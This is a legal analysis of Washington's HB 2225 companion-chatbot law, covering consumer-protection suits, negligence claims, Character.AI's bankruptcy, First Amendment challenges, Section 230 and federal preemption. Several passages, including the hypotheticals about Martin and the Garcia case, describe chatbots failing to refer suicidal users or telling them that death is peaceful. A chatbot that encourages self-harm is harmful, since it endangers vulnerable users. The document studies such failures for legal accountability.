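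Medical bills are economic losses too, but CPA claims for them usually fail. In *Ambach v. French* (2009), a patient argued that her shoulder surgery had cost her more than an alternative treatment would have. The Washington Supreme Court held that when the extra cost results from a personal injury, a plaintiff can't separate the cost from the injury and has no CPA claim.

The argument for this rule is that legislators limited the right to sue to people injured in their business or property. Nearly every physical injury produces bills, so if the bills counted as lost property, the limit would exclude almost nobody.

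The rule doesn't exempt a business merely because its product can hurt people. In a concurring opinion in *Ambach v. French*, Chambers (2009) stressed that the CPA still covers doctors and lawyers who engage in deceptive trade. In a later Court of Appeals case, a woman bought a cosmetic procedure after television advertisements presented it as quick and fairly painless. Becker (2013) held that a jury could treat the price she paid as a consumer injury even though she also alleged physical harm.

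The Washington Supreme Court narrowed the effect of *Ambach* in 2019. Two policyholders alleged that their insurers had wrongly denied benefits for medical costs, according to Justia's *Peoples v. United Servs. Auto. Ass'n (Majority)*. Lewis Brisbois' *Washington Supreme Court Expands Scope of Consumer Protection Act* explains that federal courts had been using *Ambach* to reject such claims because the medical costs resulted from an injury. The supreme court allowed the claims because the policyholders had paid for benefits they did not receive.

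### A $120 subscription

Suppose Lena pays $120 for a year of a companion app. She never mentions suicide to it. In December she learns that the crisis protocol posted on its website was never in use.

The operator has plainly violated section 5, which requires it to implement the protocol as well as write it. Lena's loss is economic, and *Peoples* helps her argue that she paid for something she didn't get. Causation is harder to prove. She could argue that the operator had no right to offer the app without a protocol, so if it had obeyed the law, she couldn't have bought the app. The operator would answer that it would have complied by switching the protocol on, and she would have paid the same $120.

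Lena's case is stronger if she read the posted protocol and chose the app partly because of it, since the false statement then led her to spend the money. If she never looked at the page, she would have to persuade the court that she wouldn't have subscribed if she had known the truth.

Her actual damages might be the full $120 she paid, or only the difference in value between an app with a working protocol and one without. The operator would favour the second measure, because she got a year of conversation. Even under the first, a judge could award at most $360 in damages after tripling. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for that sum unless the operator had to pay the legal fees. A class action could combine thousands of such claims, but many apps' terms require individual arbitration. Those terms don't bind the attorney general.

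Terms.Law's *Washington Consumer Protection Act Demand Letters* interprets the $25,000 limit as a cap on the increase over actual damages, not on actual damages themselves. Under that interpretation, the limit reduces recovery only when actual damages exceed $12,500. A user who lost $20,000 to unlawfully solicited in-app gifts could recover $45,000 instead of $60,000 in treble damages.

### Whether Washington provides statutory damages

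Statutory damages are a fixed sum that a plaintiff can claim without proving how much they lost. Washington's act provides none, as Pinto and Nalaschi report. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) says the same in its account of enforcement, but its closing advice discusses the two states together and warns of "substantial statutory damages", a warning that applies only to Oregon.

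Section 6 of HB 2225 does not set minimum damages, though the legislature has done so in another law enforced through the Consumer Protection Act. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.154.090 Unfair and deceptive act*, a person injured by immigration-services fraud can recover actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater.

| | Washington | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | A person injured in business or property | A person who suffers an injury in fact | A person with an ascertainable loss or other injury in fact |
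| Damages | Actual damages, which a judge may triple within limits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Mayer Brown notes that plaintiffs in California and Oregon can also seek injunctions and attorney's fees. The difference between those states and Washington is largest for free apps. Suppose a user tells a free companion chatbot on three nights that she wants to die and never gets a crisis referral. In Oregon, she might claim $3,000 if her distress counts as an injury and each night counts as a violation, a term Morgan Lewis says the law does not define. In Washington, she would probably recover nothing under the CPA because she has lost no money.

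### The family of a user who died

Suppose Martin, who paid the same $120 as Lena, told the same app for weeks that he wanted to die. The app never referred him to a crisis line, and he died by suicide after two days in hospital.

Under *Ambach*, his family can't use the CPA to recover the hospital bill, the funeral costs or his lost earnings, because all of them result from a personal injury. They also can't recover for grief, which isn't an economic loss. His estate could still ask for the subscription price. The operator would cite *Ambach* against that claim too, and the estate would rely on Becker's opinion, since the operator sold subscriptions while advertising a protocol that it didn't run.

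| | Lena | Martin's family |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription price under the CPA | Up to $120 | Up to $120, with more room for dispute |
| Most after tripling | $360 | $360 |
| Hospital, funeral and lost earnings | None | Not under the CPA |
| Grief | None | Not under the CPA |
| Negligence or product-liability suit | Unlikely, without physical harm | Yes |

The Consumer Protection Act (CPA) treats a user's death and a disappointing purchase as nearly the same case. The CPA has always worked this way, and the legislature chose it to enforce HB 2225. The family's main claim over a death therefore falls under other law.

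### Negligence and product liability

HB 2225 does not make the CPA the only remedy, so Martin's family can also sue for negligence. They would have to show that the operator owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused his death. A violation of HB 2225 would help them show the breach. Under RCW 5.40.050, a jury may consider the violation as evidence of negligence, but it doesn't prove negligence by itself. The jury could find that the operator violated section 5 and still decide that it acted with ordinary care, though that would be unlikely if its protocol never ran.

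Washington courts also ask whether legislators meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. Martin's family should meet that test easily. Although the act's findings focus on minors, section 5 covers users of every age and directly addresses suicide.

The claim may instead fall under Washington's product-liability law, which replaces most negligence claims about harm from a product and lets a jury consider whether the product met legislative standards. The operator might argue that a chatbot is a service, not a product. Either way, the family could seek the losses that the CPA excludes, but normally not punitive damages, which Washington courts award only where a statute allows them.

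Causation would be harder to prove than in Lena's case. The operator would argue that Martin made his own decision, or that he would have ignored a referral, and the evidence on how many people follow referrals gives some support to the second argument. The family's case would be much stronger if the transcript showed the chatbot encouraging him, because it would no longer depend only on the failure to refer him to help.

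A plaintiff generally has four years to bring a CPA claim but only three to sue for personal injury, so a family that waits for the attorney general to finish an investigation may lose the more valuable personal injury claim.

### Proving that safeguards were unreasonable

Lena and Martin's family have a simple breach to prove. Most disputes will be harder, because the operator will have safeguards that failed once.

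If a chatbot tells a suicidal user that his family will manage fine without him, the transcript proves only that the safeguards failed in that conversation. The plaintiff still has to show that the safeguards were poor.

An expert could estimate how often the language model gives a harmful reply by sending it the same messages 200 times, since its replies can vary. If 120 of the replies encouraged suicide, the operator could hardly call the original reply a fluke. If none did, the true failure rate would probably be below about 1.5% (3 divided by 200, a rule of thumb for 95% confidence). That result would help the operator but not clear it, since even a 1% rate means ten harmful replies in every thousand such conversations.

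The test works only if the expert can use the same model, system prompt, filters and memory. Companies replace models often, so the plaintiff's lawyer should promptly ask the operator to preserve the old version.

The operator's records would probably matter more than the test. Two companies' chatbots might send that same reply. Suppose one company had tested long conversations before launch and fixed the fault within a week of the first complaint, while the other had received 40 complaints over five months and decided that a better filter cost too much. A court could reasonably find that only the second company broke the law. Private plaintiffs usually see such records only after they have sued, whereas the attorney general can demand them before suing.

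A plaintiff can sometimes avoid the question of reasonableness by suing over a false promise. For example, an operator might promise on its website that a classifier checks whole conversations when the app actually uses a keyword list. Because operators must publish their protocols, plaintiffs have a definite statement to compare with what the app does.

### For and against private suits

Pincus told the House committee that many companion-chatbot companies were unscrupulous and would ignore the law if they thought they could get away with it. He considered private suits especially important because the attorney general's office was short of money. He credited Ruckle with making the case for such suits at the hearing.

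Private suits under the Consumer Protection Act only partly solve the problem of enforcing HB 2225, because a user who has paid nothing will struggle to show a loss. For free apps, the attorney general may be the only realistic enforcer.

The industry's fear of many lawsuits looks exaggerated. Pinto and Nalaschi note that section 6 follows the enforcement clause of Washington's My Health My Data Act, a health-privacy law. Many people expected that law to produce a great many suits, but it had not done so by March 2026. The comparison isn't perfect, since a teenager's death is more likely to attract lawyers than a data-sharing violation. But those lawyers would bring negligence and product claims, which don't depend on section 6.

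The Reason Foundation was more concerned about what courts would have to decide than about the number of suits. It expected litigation over tone, context and intent because legislators had not defined terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise". Regulators and judges might reach inconsistent conclusions.

Its proposed defence for good-faith operators would not have solved that problem, because the draft excluded violations of the rules on sexual content and manipulative techniques for minors, where both terms appear. The defence would have helped mainly with the crisis duties.

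The draft was also less strict than the foundation described. The foundation wrote that operators would have to show that they had "maintained and implemented" the crisis protocol, but the draft required them only to take reasonable steps to adopt one. The company that sold Lena her subscription could have argued that it had adopted a protocol by writing and posting one.

A defence would be easier to justify if it covered only operators that can prove they tested their safeguards and promptly fixed known faults. Under the enacted law, though, that evidence already helps an operator show that its measures were reasonable. The evidence would not excuse a missing notice or referral, but those duties are clear enough that operators have little need for such a defence.

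### When the operator is bankrupt

A judgment is worth little if the company can't pay it. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It owed more than $50 million and had a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Two days later, 40 attorneys general, including Washington's, filed the notice mentioned earlier. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains their concern that a buyer could reverse the company's restrictions on minors' access, since the company had adopted them voluntarily. The states reserved the right to challenge a sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the filing was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection. It also could not have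 enforced HB 2225, which had not yet taken effect.

*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract for bidders left out all nine of the attorneys general's conditions. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the states objected to the Disney deal on 11 November and that the court, at their urging, ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. The data for sale included private chats and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The states warned that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete this data.

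A little-known company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the app at auction for $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's announcement, values the bid at over $32 million including other consideration, and says that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts and data. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The two deals would bring in about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the debts, even before deducting the costs of the case.

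Bankruptcy pauses most private suits against a company, and people with claims have to share whatever money remains. A state can usually continue a case enforcing its consumer laws and have a court set the penalty, but it has to wait with other creditors to collect. An injunction against the bankrupt company may also be useless once someone else runs the app.

The court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, to the extent the law allows. The buyer in such a sale generally doesn't take on the seller's past liabilities, which is why the states wanted protections in the sale itself. The buyer is still responsible for its own conduct after the sale. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close the sale around 31 December. If the sale closes then and the app remains available in Washington,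 Smirks and Pangs will need a working crisis protocol the next day.

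## First Amendment and federal-law objections

An operator that doesn't want to run a crisis protocol could ask a federal court to block HB 2225. As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known suits against it or any other state's companion-chatbot law, although California's took effect that January. Companies may find these laws tolerable, or they may fear bad publicity from challenging a suicide-prevention measure.

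AI companies have challenged other kinds of state AI law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI requested an emergency order three days before the ban took effect and nearly three months after it became law. The judge refused the request, and in September also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay, without discussing whether the ban was likely to be constitutional. xAI has appealed.

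Ferguson signed HB 2225 more than eight months ago, so a company that sued this month could face the same complaint about delay. But the Minnesota decision doesn't bind judges in Washington, and an operator could still raise a constitutional defence if the attorney general sued it.

A lawsuit can also lead a state to change a law without a ruling. xAI sued Colorado over an earlier AI law on algorithmic discrimination, citing First Amendment and equal-protection grounds, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department sued too. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices in May, before any court had ruled.

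### Whether chatbot output is speech

The free-speech case against HB 2225's crisis protocol rests on four claims:

- the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes;
- limits on self-harm content single out speech because of its subject;
- required referrals and published protocols force a company to speak;
- a state may do these things only if it passes a test that most laws fail.

The compelled-speech objection doesn't depend entirely on how courts treat a chatbot's replies, because a company's web page is the company's own speech.

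The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of talking to Character.AI's characters. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

The judge did not rule that chatbots have no protection. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, calling the ruling a "punt". The judge also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive information. Character Technologies sought permission for an immediate appeal, with support from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character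 Technologies, Inc*. But NPR reports that Setzer's family settled in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. The Minnesota decision, the closest known ruling from 2026, also left the question open.

FIRE argues that people have always used tools to express themselves and that AI is another tool. Branum fears that if the First Amendment doesn't protect chatbots' output, states could restrict it because of its viewpoint, for example by forbidding chatbots to criticise a legislature's policies. AEI's *Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots* argues that the lawsuits would sacrifice the rights of the more than 20 million people who used Character.AI each month to protect some minors.

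Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, answers that a chatbot's output isn't meant to communicate any person's thoughts, since nobody at the company chose the words or even knew of them. *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) adds that chatbots deserve much weaker protection because they are interactive services that respond to individual users, unlike the "modern public squares" of social media.

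Bergman's point is a good answer to a company claiming that the chatbot expresses the company's own views, but a weaker one to users. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, and a student reading a chatbot's account of Cato's death has an interest in it whoever or whatever wrote it. Washington would be unwise to rest its defence on persuading a court that no chatbot output is speech.

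### The limits on self-harm content

If chatbot output is speech, the duty to prevent certain replies is the hardest part of the protocol to defend. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Washington's duty covers replies that encourage self-harm or explain how to commit it, but not replies on unrelated topics.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such a law. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Washington could avoid that test for any replies that the First Amendment does not protect, just as it does not protect some speech that helps a person commit a crime.

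Two state courts have ruled in cases against people who urged others to kill themselves. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting, which can include giving a particular person instructions. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text to go through with his suicide.

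Neither decision binds a court hearing a challenge to HB 2225, and both concerned people who knew what they were doing. But they suggest that Washington could more easily defend restrictions on instructions than on encouragement. Washington already makes it a felony to knowingly aid a suicide attempt, and a chatbot's instructions go to one person who has asked for them, unlike a passage in a library book.

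The word "encouraging" is more open to challenge. If an adult asks a chatbot to argue that suicide can be rational, and it presents the Stoic case with some force, the operator could say that the act requires it to suppress a philosophical position. Washington would reply that the duty applies to encouragement of actual self-injury and requires only reasonable measures. That reading would permit most discussion of suicide, but the text doesn't state it explicitly.

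Washington lets some terminally ill adults obtain life-ending medication, so a challenger could argue that HB 2225 stops chatbots from explaining a lawful procedure. The state can respond by pointing to its Death with Dignity Act, which provides that actions taken under it are not suicide for any legal purpose.

Washington could easily establish an interest in preventing suicide, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997) when it upheld the state's ban on assisted suicide. The state would have more trouble showing that chatbots cause harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors, partly because California hadn't shown that the games caused harm. HB 2225's findings cite no study, so Washington would need outside evidence, such as the companion-app tests by Liao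 and colleagues. Those tests used simulated users, though, so they can't show how many deaths dangerous replies cause.

Thayer thinks newer precedents make regulation easier to defend, above all *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. Masnick and Gellis criticize the same trend in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt. After an appeals court ruled for Ohio's social-media law in June 2026, they complained that *Paxton* was already helping states restrict teenagers' access to other sites.

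*Paxton* supports Washington's law less strongly than it supports age-verification laws. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep sexual material from minors and the burden on adults was incidental. It has not recognised a similar category for speech about self-harm. Washington's duty also deliberately limits what adults can receive.

### The required referral

The duty to refer users is the easiest to defend because it adds a few facts to a conversation and leaves the operator free to say anything else.

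Two Supreme Court cases on compelled notices support different conclusions. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) upheld a rule requiring lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to disclose that clients who lost might owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a company to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

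*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California rule requiring pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The court held that the rule was probably unconstitutional because the notice advertised other providers' services and dealt with a controversial subject.

An operator could fairly argue that it, too, must advertise someone else's service, a crisis line. It could also argue that *Zauderer* covers commercial speech such as advertising, and that a companion chatbot's conversation is closer to a story than to an advertisement. On that view, requiring the chatbot to interrupt the story with a state-mandated message would be like requiring a novelist to print such a message in the middle of a chapter.

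The comparison with *NIFLA* fails because the notice in that case was controversial and a crisis referral is not. The pregnancy centres existed to oppose what the notice offered, whereas companion apps have no mission to keep users away from hotlines. The *NIFLA* court also said it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Washington, has since applied *Zauderer* to a safety notice about mobile phones. Washington's legislators prescribed no script, so the operator can choose its own words and put the referral in a separate banner. Even under strict scrutiny, it is difficult to think of a less restrictive way to tell a suicidal user where to get help.

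Lawsuits over social-media warnings may soon test some of this reasoning. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced that the trade group NetChoice had sued on 13 November over state-written warnings that New York will require platforms to display. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, describes a suit against California's version. That suit matters more for Washington because any appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers both states.

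Washington's referral could survive even if California loses. The social-media warnings present a contested view of the platform's effect on mental health, whereas a hotline number includes no claim that the chatbot is bad for the user.

FIRE objects to a New York bill, S 5668, that would go much further than HB 2225. It would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours after signs of possible self-harm, cutting the user off from all further conversation, lawful or not. The objection is much weaker against Washington's protocol, which lets the conversation continue. The duty to detect signs of suicide is even further from regulating speech, because it governs how the company analyses messages. Users' objections to that duty are mostly about privacy.

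### The published protocol and count

The leading case against compulsory reports is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made large social-media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that the law compelled companies to express opinions on contested political subjects, and applied strict scrutiny.

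An operator could argue that that case applies to HB 2225. To describe its safeguards, the operator has to explain what it treats as a sign of suicidal thinking and what it won't let its chatbot write, and people disagree about both. The argument is stronger because the act requires "the details" of the protocol, not just a short summary.

Still, describing how a banner works is very different from taking a public position on what counts as hate speech. The yearly count is safer still, because it records something the company did. The court in *X Corp.* suggested that California could have informed consumers by requiring companies to disclose whether they moderated certain categories, without requiring them to define those categories. Washington could similarly defend its rule by accepting a factual account of an operator's safeguards without demanding the operator's views about suicide.

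The publication duty therefore looks harder to defend than the referral but much easier to defend than the limit on encouragement. If a court struck down only the word "encouraging", the act's severability clause would favour keeping the other safeguards, including the limit on instructions.

An injunction might not end an operator's exposure to lawsuits. A company would normally sue the attorney general, and an order against the attorney general doesn't automatically stop users from bringing their own claims under the Consumer Protection Act.

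### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a stranger posts a defamatory restaurant review, the restaurant can usually sue the stranger but not the review site. The law overrides state laws that would impose inconsistent liability.

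Section 230's liability shield doesn't cover content that the company helped create. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When a company's model writes a new sentence for a suicidal user, the company appears to be at least partly responsible for that sentence.

An operator could answer that the model learned from text other people wrote and is responding to the user's prompt. That argument would stretch the phrase "provided by another" a long way, because neither the people who wrote the training text nor the user wrote the reply. The Ninth Circuit held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) that a site loses Section 230 immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, which may suggest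 that its lawyers didn't find the defense promising.

The defence is more likely to succeed when a chatbot shows the user someone else's words unchanged, such as a passage from an online forum. Characters designed by users are an intermediate case. Suppose a stranger created Rowan, Dana's companion from the earlier example, and described him as a gloomy poet. The stranger wrote the description, but if Rowan told Dana that death was peaceful, the company's model would have generated that line.

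Appeals courts have said little about whether Section 230 covers generated text, so an operator might still raise it as a defence. The defence would be almost useless against the referral and publication duties, because neither makes the operator liable for what someone else wrote.

### The executive orders

Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law displaces state law when the two conflict or when Congress expressly overrides the states. Preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation that Congress authorised, so the president can't preempt state law by executive order alone.

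President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, leaves HB 2225 in force but puts pressure on states. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. If the administration opposed HB 2225, it would presumably challenge the law's publication duty first.

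The order's exception for child safety applies only to its planned proposal to Congress, which must not recommend overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child-safety protections. The exception doesn't bar the task force from suing over such a law or protect the state's broadband money.

HB 2225's crisis protocol covers adults as well as minors, so the law isn't solely a child-safety law. Federal officials could treat the special rules for minors as child-safety rules and the protocol as ordinary AI regulation.

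Later federal moves followed the same approach. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's earlier AI act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even under the commission's theory, a challenger to HB 2225 would have to identify a federal scheme that conflicts with giving suicidal users a hotline number.

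In June 2026, the president issued another order, on AI innovation and security. NPR quotes the White House as refusing "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". This statement of policy leaves Washington's statute in force. ABC News reported that month, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026), that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

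The industry's practical complaint is more serious than the orders' legal effect. Gluck and Fryc count nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, and a small company can't easily follow every variation. It might argue that this patchwork burdens interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork sold in the state, although most of the pigs were raised elsewhere. Washington's law similarly regulates chatbots offered to people in the state. A company can also meet most of the crisis rules with one good protocol, so differences among those rules are a weaker reason for federal intervention than conflicting definitions or age rules.

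### Congress after the November elections

Congress could settle the matter by statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the override covered laws "targeting the development of AI models". HB 2225 regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public, so most of it would have had a good chance of surviving.

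The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would preserve protections for minors, generally applicable laws, and rules for deployers, the companies that put AI systems into use.

The exception for deployers matters most to adults. It would preserve the crisis protocol for users of every age if courts treated an operator as a deployer. But OpenAI and Anthropic both develop models and offer chatbots. Either could argue that Washington was regulating it as a developer, because publishing safeguards is risk transparency or because counting crisis referrals is incident reporting. A start-up that rents its model would find that argument much harder to make.

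Democrats won the House in November and take control in January. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. That should favor Washington's law, though someone would still have to decide which laws were more protective. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January, and any successor would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

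A compromise that preserved only state laws protecting children would still let Washington require a crisis referral for Dana, who is 17, but perhaps not for Martin, the adult subscriber in the earlier example. Operators often don't know which users are minors, so a cautious operator would keep the protocol running for everyone. An operator that wanted to save money could check ages and turn it off for adults.
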